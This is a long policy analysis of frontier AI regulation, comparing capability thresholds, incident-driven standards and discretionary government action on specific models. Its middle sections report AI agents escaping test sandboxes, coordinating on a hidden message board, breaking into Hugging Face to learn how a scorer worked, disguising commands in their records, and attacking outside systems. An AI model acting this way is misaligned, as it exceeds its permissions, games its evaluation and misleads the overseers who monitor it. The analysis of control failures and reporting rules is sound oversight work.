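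The American measures leave developers even more room to set their own thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. The bill would have a new under secretary at the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, but it does not direct this official to choose the thresholds.

This undermines the argument from equal treatment. If every company chooses its own thresholds, two companies with equally dangerous models can owe the public different protection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve developers' policies include capability thresholds, but those thresholds aren't necessarily the same. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to level 3 on its own scale because the model could plausibly help people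 with basic technical training make known biological weapons. An outsider can't easily tell whether Google would have put the same model above or below its critical level.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's decision to let companies design their own precautions. Companies have much of the technical expertise, and a government that legislates too early may be stuck with rules that don't work. SB 53 is meant to get evidence from companies so that later rules can be better. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it becomes weaker as the evidence accumulates.

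California may already be moving away from letting companies set their own baseline standards. In November, a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set them instead, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wanted critical incidents reported within 48 hours. It suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, because an auditor who depends on a company for work has a reason to be lenient. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes a METR employee who told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

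The FRONTIER Act divides developers into three groups. Suppose a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but has spent only $900 million on AI development over the past three years. It would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical incidents. If its three-year spending reached $1 billion and its revenue over the same period exceeded $50 million, it would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. With $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, it would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months.

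The verifier would assess whether the company's precautions ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, rather than compare the model with a capability threshold. Under this test, a very dangerous model could pass if it were also very useful, and two careful verifiers could easily disagree about the same model.

Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on matters such as audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision also expands incident reporting and adds audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their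 successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Neither account mentions a different compute trigger.

### A public hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, proposes that government agencies, not developers, choose the thresholds. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, as they do in large banks, and check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

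The paper borrows from two older scales. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the effects of an accident could reach. An accident could do serious harm beyond the site at a Category 1 facility, across much of the site at a Category 2 facility, and only close by at a Category 3 facility. Staff often work out the category by comparing the amount of radioactive material in the building with published limits.

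The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's laboratory manual describes four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff work on an open bench with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola inside sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply.

AI is closer to the biological case than to the nuclear one, where an inspector can weigh the plutonium. A laboratory has to judge a microbe together with what its staff plan to do with it. A virus, for example, may need stronger containment if they intend to grow it in large quantities or turn it into a mist. Similarly, a model with internet access and the ability to run programs may be more hazardous than the same model when it only answers questions. An AI scale would therefore have to grade the model and its setting together, and a developer that added new tools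 would need a fresh assessment.

The paper leaves the agencies to decide how many levels to set and which test results separate them. These are the hardest parts of the job, and six months seems optimistic for them. Still, this is the only one of these proposals under which a government would both define the dangerous capabilities and decide what protection they require, so it fits the argument from equal treatment better than any of the five instruments in the table.

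### Security levels for weights

RAND's five security levels rank protection against theft by how capable a thief it should stop. Level 2 should stop a skilled hacker working alone for a few weeks. Level 4 should stop a routine operation by a leading state hacking agency, which RAND imagines as about 100 people with a year and $10 million. Level 5 should stop a top-priority operation, which RAND imagines as about 1,000 people with up to $1 billion. The gap in resources between levels 4 and 5 helps explain why level 5 still exists mostly as proposals.

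A capability standard could require level 3 for Heron, because criminals would want it, and level 4 or 5 for a model that could design new pathogens, because states would want it too. None of the American instruments does this. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers explain how they protect their weights, but it doesn't specify a level.

Some developers refer to RAND's levels voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, examined one developer's framework that mentioned levels 2, 3 and 4 but did not specify the measures for reaching them. The developer said it expected those measures to change substantially. Leaving them out is reasonable, since a list of products and settings would soon be out of date, but it gives outsiders no way to check whether the developer has reached a given level. A verifier could test this by hiring a team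 to try to steal a dummy file, with the budget and time that RAND assumes for an attacker at that level.

There is little public evidence about which levels developers have reached, and the estimate mentioned earlier was only a speaker's guess. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing American weights. This is unconfirmed, but if it is happening, thresholds for weight security are already late, and no later rule can recover the stolen weights.

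### Stale thresholds

Critics of thresholds point out that AI changes faster than legislation. A score that only one model could reach in January may be common by December. The regulator might then impose strict safeguards on models that no longer add to the danger, or still be testing for last year's attacks.

Supporters reply that a legislature can define the hazard and the duty in the statute and let an agency revise the score. In the hospital example, the statute would require strong safeguards for any model that could help a small gang shut down hospitals, and the regulator would decide each year which practice networks best test for that ability. The FRONTIER Act contains parts of this approach. The under secretary would review the rules for safety frameworks every year, and a verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Frequent revision makes planning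 harder, so an agency would need to give notice of changes.

A threshold can also move automatically. The Frontier Model Forum's scale measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, so the baseline rises as those tools improve. This keeps the scale up to date. But if a company publishes the weights of a powerful hacking model, every later jailbreak that gives similar help adds nothing to what attackers can already download. It therefore gets 0 points for capability gain, even though hospitals are in more danger than before the model was published.

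The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from a source other than an AI foundation model, such as a textbook. The exclusion doesn't apply to information available only from a rival's chatbot. However, another clause in the same definition covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a free model is public. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words about foundation models to that clause too.

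### Compute as a proxy

Training compute can understate or overstate a model's danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a dangerous model may eventually be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A model above that threshold may be poor at all the dangerous tasks the legislature is worried about. Training compute also doesn't reflect differences in safeguards, such as those between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model.

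Thresholds based on revenue or spending have similar faults. CNA reported that in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that the government review models from companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute for training frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. These thresholds leave out a small company with an unusually capable model. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the spending test in the FRONTIER Act as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

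The best defence of compute thresholds is that they should only decide which models must undergo capability testing. Before training begins there is no model to examine, and officials can't run expensive evaluations on every model. The capability test then decides which safeguards are required. Under such a law, if a model without dangerous capabilities falls above the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because nobody has to test it.

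Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations, after considering other evidence about its capabilities and reach. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision. The under secretary would review the compute threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but could only raise it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary models start to exceed it. If better algorithms make smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

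OpenAI has suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Whether or not that works, Congress could fix much of the present bill by letting the under secretary lower the threshold and designate individual models that do badly on a capability test.

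## The case for learning standards from incidents

A regulator who sets a capability threshold has to predict how a model could do harm, and supporters of incident-driven standards doubt that anyone can do this well for such a new technology. Suppose a legislature had passed a law in April 2026 requiring developers to keep AI agents off the internet while training or testing them. OpenAI could have shown that it had switched off internet access in many environments. It ran its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what an agent can affect outside them, and it had tested the one it used. Some of its agents had still reached the internet by late May by finding a way out through the server that supplied them with software.

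A careful forecaster would probably have listed "an agent escapes from its sandbox" as a possible failure. Anyone would have been much less likely to list hundreds of agents using a software server as a noticeboard to plan break-ins. After this happened, investigators could find out which control failed, which ones were missing and roughly when somebody could have stopped it. Standards writers can turn such findings into requirements with much less guesswork.

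Legislators also find it easier to pass a rule when they can name a company the rule would have protected. A developer that calls the rule unnecessary then has to explain why a real break-in doesn't justify it, which is harder than disputing a forecast. But a vivid incident can help a bad rule pass too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face over several days without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when the company was training research models it did not plan to release. Agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart began leaving files for one another on the software server, and some used the server to reach the internet.

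One of OpenAI's teams noticed signs of both in late May. By 4 July the agents were using the server so heavily that it stopped working. The security team closed one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. But the people leading that response did not realise the board existed or understand what it meant, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

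The test behind the attack, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were unsolved ones.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without exploiting anything. They carried on because they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained a code, and METR found that they were interested in Hugging Face mostly to learn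 how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. Some agents had refused to take part, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but the others continued.

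Several kinds of control failed. The sandbox gave agents access to a shared server with flaws that OpenAI did not know about. The company had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It had also left off the protections it gives to customers. OpenAI later found that restoring the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out.

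OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Incident-driven standards are meant to draw on findings like this, which identify a precaution worth requiring and give some idea of how much it would have helped. But this finding may overstate the benefit, because OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned about this attack. Hindsight bias could also inflate the estimate. OpenAI does not say how well the monitors would catch a different attack.

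The independent evidence covers controls less fully than behaviour. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) explains that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs. A regulator who wants to know which safeguards failed therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI.

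METR also acknowledges that its team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. While editing, the team considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, although it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller inquiry METR wants. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's repairs would address the cause. This could take weeks or months and would require much more access than companies usually give.

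### The other incidents of 2026

Other developers soon disclosed cases of their own. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The article's own tally, which includes other documented cases, is over 80. About half of the incidents affected somebody outside the company.

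Anthropic's best-known cases had a more ordinary cause than OpenAI's. Because of a misunderstanding, the company and an outside evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet while telling the models they were in an offline simulation. A malicious software package from these tests ended up on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. In a separate case, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days.

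An OpenAI agent also got into the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the breach. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

These delays are a problem for anyone who wants to base rules on incidents. A law that requires a report within 72 hours of discovery achieves little if discovery takes 72 days. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, similarly told Infosecurity Magazine that compulsory reporting will only have an effect if organisations also monitor their agents in real time. His company has an obvious interest in such monitoring, but the delays support his argument.

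### The practices of 16 October

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published the *Key Practices* mentioned earlier, ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA notes that the agencies were thinking particularly of unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, a description that fits the models behind the July attack quite well.

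The practices follow an incident through five stages:

1. **Prepare.** The operator limits what agents can reach, builds a way to stop them quickly, and rehearses its response (practices 1 and 2).
2. **Detect.** It watches for unexpected activity and tests whether its monitors can withstand an agent that attacks them (3 and 4).
3. **Respond.** It preserves evidence, shuts down the agents involved and pauses similar ones (5 and 6).
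4. **Recover.** It rebuilds from clean copies and checks the containment before restarting (7).
5. **Report.** It informs the victims, the government and, where appropriate, the public (8 to 10).

Most of the summer's failures correspond to a practice on this list. The pairing below is inferred from the published accounts, since the agencies did not write the practices to comment on particular companies.

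| What went wrong in 2026 | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reached one another and the internet through a shared server | Use single-use infrastructure where possible, and send necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway |
| OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the hacking tests | Monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network |
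| Agents experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions | Keep agents away from logs and monitoring processes |
| OpenAI resumed testing before it understood how agents were communicating | Before restarting, check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it |
| Anthropic and its partner left test machines online by mistake | Assess the risks before a run, and start only when senior leaders are satisfied |
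| Victims waited months for notice | Inform everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target |

Incident-driven rules depend on accurate records. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another. These were all small experiments that a reader could easily spot, but if agents get better at this, investigators may draw the wrong lesson from a false transcript. The agencies also advise operators to check key facts with humans and with AI models from a different family than the one under investigation, and to keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected.

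If an incident happens during training, the developer has to be careful that its repair does not reward the behaviour that caused the incident or teach the model to hide it. National Law Review calls this "training-safe recovery", and it has no close equivalent in ordinary computer security. For example, a developer that penalises agents only when a monitor catches them may end up with agents that avoid the monitor.

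The practices in the table carry out a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan and build on a workshop NIST held in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, so they are not simply a response to the Hugging Face attack. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for that workshop, already discussed how the government should prepare for AI systems that fail. Officials therefore began the work because they expected failures, and the summer's events probably gave them better examples and a more attentive audience.

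#### What counts as a control incident

The word "uninstructed" in the agencies' definition matters to a regulator because instructed and uninstructed acts need different fixes. If an agent followed a planted command, the developer has to make it better at ignoring commands from strangers. If nobody gave a command, investigators have to look at how the developer trained the agent, what behavior it rewarded and what it let the agent access. A regulator who mixed the two kinds of report could easily prescribe the wrong fix.

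The definition covers more than hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes an unauthorised payment. OpenAI's message board in May was probably already a control incident, because the agents had broken the limits on communication and internet access. It was a near miss only compared with the much larger break-in that followed.

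The word "uninstructed" is hard to apply when agents give orders to each other. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to attack Hugging Face because the task did not cover it. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, and the first one went ahead. That instruction came from neither the operator nor an adversary, so under the definition the act should still count as uninstructed.

The Anthropic cases are harder. A model that has been told it is in a simulation may attack a real company while doing roughly what the testers asked. If so, the testers arguably instructed the attack, and the agencies would treat it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, even though the victim suffers the same damage.

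TechRadar's author argues from the victim's side that the definition, by excluding agents that obey a planted command, leaves out a danger that companies using agents face every day. The author also complains that the practices address only organisations that train, test or deploy agents, when none of the listed victims was training or testing one at the time. This is a fair description of a gap, but guidance for AI laboratories does not also have to serve everyone they might harm.

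All ten practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The definitions may also appear in contracts and insurance forms. The practices could then acquire some legal force through lawsuits before any legislature votes on them.

### From reports to rules

Learning from many incidents requires a system for collecting reports, in addition to investigations of individual incidents. Aviation has had such a system for decades, and Britain is trying to include one in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services such as hospitals and water companies.

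The July attack influenced the bill fairly directly. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee letter of 4 September, raised the attack with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko cited the attack in support of amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the government would amend the bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks. He said the changes would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and would make sure somebody could properly review serious cases.

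The government tabled an amendment a week later. The amendment aims to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers plan to consult industry and set out the details in secondary legislation, meaning rules they make under a power in the Act.

Suppose an agent that manages a water company's servers deletes backups that nobody asked it to touch. Ministers ask how this happened and learn that the agent had inherited an administrator's permissions. Two hospitals then report the same weakness. Ministers now have good grounds for a regulation against giving agents such permissions, and they can make it without another Act of Parliament. The three reports would show that the weakness is real, but not how often it leads to harm, because organisations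 that had given agents the same permissions without any trouble would have nothing to report.

It is not yet clear which incidents the amendment would cover. Miller says in *Cyber security* that the amendment's central clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller works for HelmGuard, whose agent once tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. The company's defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident. Miller says that under the bill a company would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all. This would be much less than Narayan's speech seemed to promise.

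Others worry that the clause is too broad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The clause probably has to apply abroad to some extent, since a British hospital may use an agent from a Californian developer and the useful evidence will be in California. But a power to ask for evidence about a specific incident is easier to justify than a general power to inspect.

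In the United States, NIST plans to revise its main guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that one part may cover attacks on AI systems and another may cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended acts. NIST also wants a standing group where organisations can share what they have learned. This would improve guidance without requiring anyone to report incidents.

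OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint published on 21 October, cites the company's investigations of the Hugging Face attack and other misbehaviour as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. It proposes a cycle in which governments adopt the safeguards most people already agree on, learn from experience and tighten the rules. Governments would require developers, the services that host models, the organisations that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control.

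The July attack is strong evidence for duties on developers that test powerful agents with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI was doing, but weak evidence for duties on ordinary users, who had nothing to do with it. The blueprint also proposes that governments give cyber defenders advanced AI, which OpenAI sells. A company that draws general lessons from its own failure has some freedom to choose them, though this doesn't make the proposals wrong.

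### Irreversible harm and near misses

The main objection to incident-driven standards is that some harms are irreversible, which also underlies the case for capability thresholds. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell develop this objection in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a response to calls for regulators to demand strong evidence before they act. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure, because researchers have the least evidence about them. They also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation.

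Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, took a similar view of the recent break-ins. He said in an NCSC statement that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough", and that developers need strong safeguards from the outset. One of the investigators of the July attack, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get.

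Supporters of learning from incidents reply that governments do not have to wait for a disaster, because near misses and minor incidents come first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been communicating and reaching the internet without permission for weeks. If OpenAI had been required to report this in May, and somebody had understood the report, a regulator could have ordered better isolation before any outside company was harmed.

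The evidence did exist, but the same history shows how easily people can fail to use it. OpenAI had more information than any regulator would have had, and its staff still treated the July outage as a server problem. Early reports are useful only if somebody has the time and expertise to recognise a pattern in them, and the authority to stop a test. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alarm is false. A public standard could require something similar, and an outside authority could check that developers comply.

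The reply also works better for some dangers than for others. Escaping agents tend to cause smaller failures before a large one. But a spy who copies a model's weights may leave no trace, and if a model helps somebody make a dangerous virus, the first sign could be an outbreak. A developer can count the suspicious requests that its safeguards block, but it can learn little from them about the ones that get through.

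Casper and his co-authors recommend that governments actively seek evidence through policies such as model registration, mandatory outside risk assessments and incident reporting. People on both sides of the dispute can therefore support a reporting law now, though they disagree about what developers must do in the meantime.

OpenAI's repairs after the July attack draw on both approaches. It now requires reasoning monitors for all trial-and-error training and all testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol works with tools. The company learned from an incident that it needed the monitors, but it uses a capability threshold to decide where to run them.

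## The case for acting on a particular model first

Regulators need months to write a good capability threshold or to investigate an incident properly. People who favour acting first think a government can't always wait that long. They want officials to be free to restrict or clear a particular model now, and to write general rules later, when people understand the technology better.

The main supporters of this view work in the Trump administration, and they have mostly explained it in short remarks to reporters. No official appears to have given a full defense of it.

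### The reasons for discretion

The simplest reason to act on a particular model first is speed. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a day after White House officials heard about Amazon's finding. It could not have acted that quickly by proposing a rule and inviting comments. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later".

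The case for acting first is that suspending a harmless model deprives its users of it for a few weeks and loses the company money, whereas leaving a dangerous one running may give an attacker knowledge that nobody can take back. But mistaken suspensions do much more harm if officials make them often. Anthropic objected that recalling a widely used product over such a minor finding would, if applied as a general standard, halt new releases across the industry.

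Speed also helps only while the developer controls the model. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled the copies.

Officials may also know things they can't publish. Suppose an American agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign military unit is using a chatbot to plan attacks on power stations. If the government publishes the message, the unit learns that someone is intercepting its communications. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reported a similar, still unproven suspicion behind the June order. A government with a weak case could also say that its evidence must stay secret, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

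Discretion lets officials judge the company as well as the model. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's claim that Anthropic's response to the reported weakness had damaged the government's trust. A regulator could reasonably worry more about a developer that ignores warnings than about one that fixes problems the same day, and a threshold based on test scores would not reflect that difference. However, the government and Anthropic still disagree about what officials told the company and when.

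Another reason is that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. A Semafor columnist answered complaints about secret testing by writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The columnist thinks private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does, and that early access mainly gives officials a head start on new hacking abilities. If so, a detailed standard written today would probably be wrong and slow to change. Weak science is also a poor basis for restricting a single model, but officials can withdraw a mistaken order within weeks.

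The administration also wants to avoid a licensing system, in which companies need government approval before releasing a model. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that he did not want a "top-down regulatory regime" applied uniformly across the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reports that he warned against overregulation again two days later. Trump had given a similar reason in May, when he cancelled the signing of an early draft of his executive order on AI security. According to Fortune (2026), he said that America was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

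### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers and a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The tests include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

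Suppose the company that trained Heron, the invented model that could take over hospital networks, decides to take part. It asks the government whether Heron is covered, and the NSA's director decides that it is. The company and the government then choose trusted partners, such as banks and hospitals, to get Heron early so they can repair their systems. Government testers can have access for up to 30 days before the partners do. If the partners are due to receive Heron on 1 October, testing could start on 1 September, even if the public doesn't get it until December.

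The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

The order therefore includes a capability threshold, but the public can't see it and it covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would presumably fall below it.

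Under section 3(c) of EO 14409, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline under export-control law, which EO 14409 does not mention. A National Law Review article mistakenly attributes the department's June order to EO 14409, and also describes the 30-day access as a requirement. The June order did not breach EO 14409, because section 3(c) limits only its own section and section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing powers alone.

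The two are harder to reconcile as policy. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the executive order and argues that several separate steps now amount to licensing. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* quotes Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who similarly describes a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

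OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best example. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" that the government's request had turned a planned open launch into the limited release of 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release, which followed the next day. OpenAI had just seen what happened to a rival, and it waited for permission without any published conditions for getting it. A supporter of acting first could fairly reply that 13 days is short compared with the delay a formal licensing system might impose.

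The Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to give the president a temporary emergency power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A government could therefore act quickly without keeping its general rules secret.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, according to an official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August officials told a group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, that the framework would stay private and that they would hold a public event to promote it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

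At first the White House gave no reason. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them on 1 September. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House defended the secrecy by saying national-security tests could contain classified information. A spokesperson added that even if material was unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast" it.

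The government withheld all 30 records it had found and gave its legal grounds in a letter on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it withheld them despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the records.

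| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, which the government cites on its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

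The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to fail them. The partner lists probably deserve some protection too, because a thief could use them to find out which companies have an unreleased model.

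Giving all seven pages of the framework the same protection is much harder to justify. Officials have already briefed several large companies on it, and some of it presumably deals with ordinary matters such as how to apply. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

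Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out Protect Democracy's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers can use them, without outside oversight. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out while the partner lists are secret. A judge in a freedom-of-information case can read the records in private and decide whether the government's grounds for withholding them are valid, though no court appears to have done so yet.

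### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It proposes four layers of control for each company:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
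2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

None of these layers gives the government a role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company will presumably choose its own. Two auditors could then use tests of very different difficulty and both report that a company's controls work.

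Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains why it is not legally binding. The writer used to negotiate agreements for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for national-security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The AI companies instead signed a statement that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

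The closing passage is slightly firmer than this suggests. The companies call themselves "committed" to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Still, suppose an auditor finds that a company's agents can reach the internet during tests, and the board committee decides to deal with this next year. The accord calls for prompt repairs, but it sets no penalty for slow ones and doesn't require the auditor to tell anyone outside the company.

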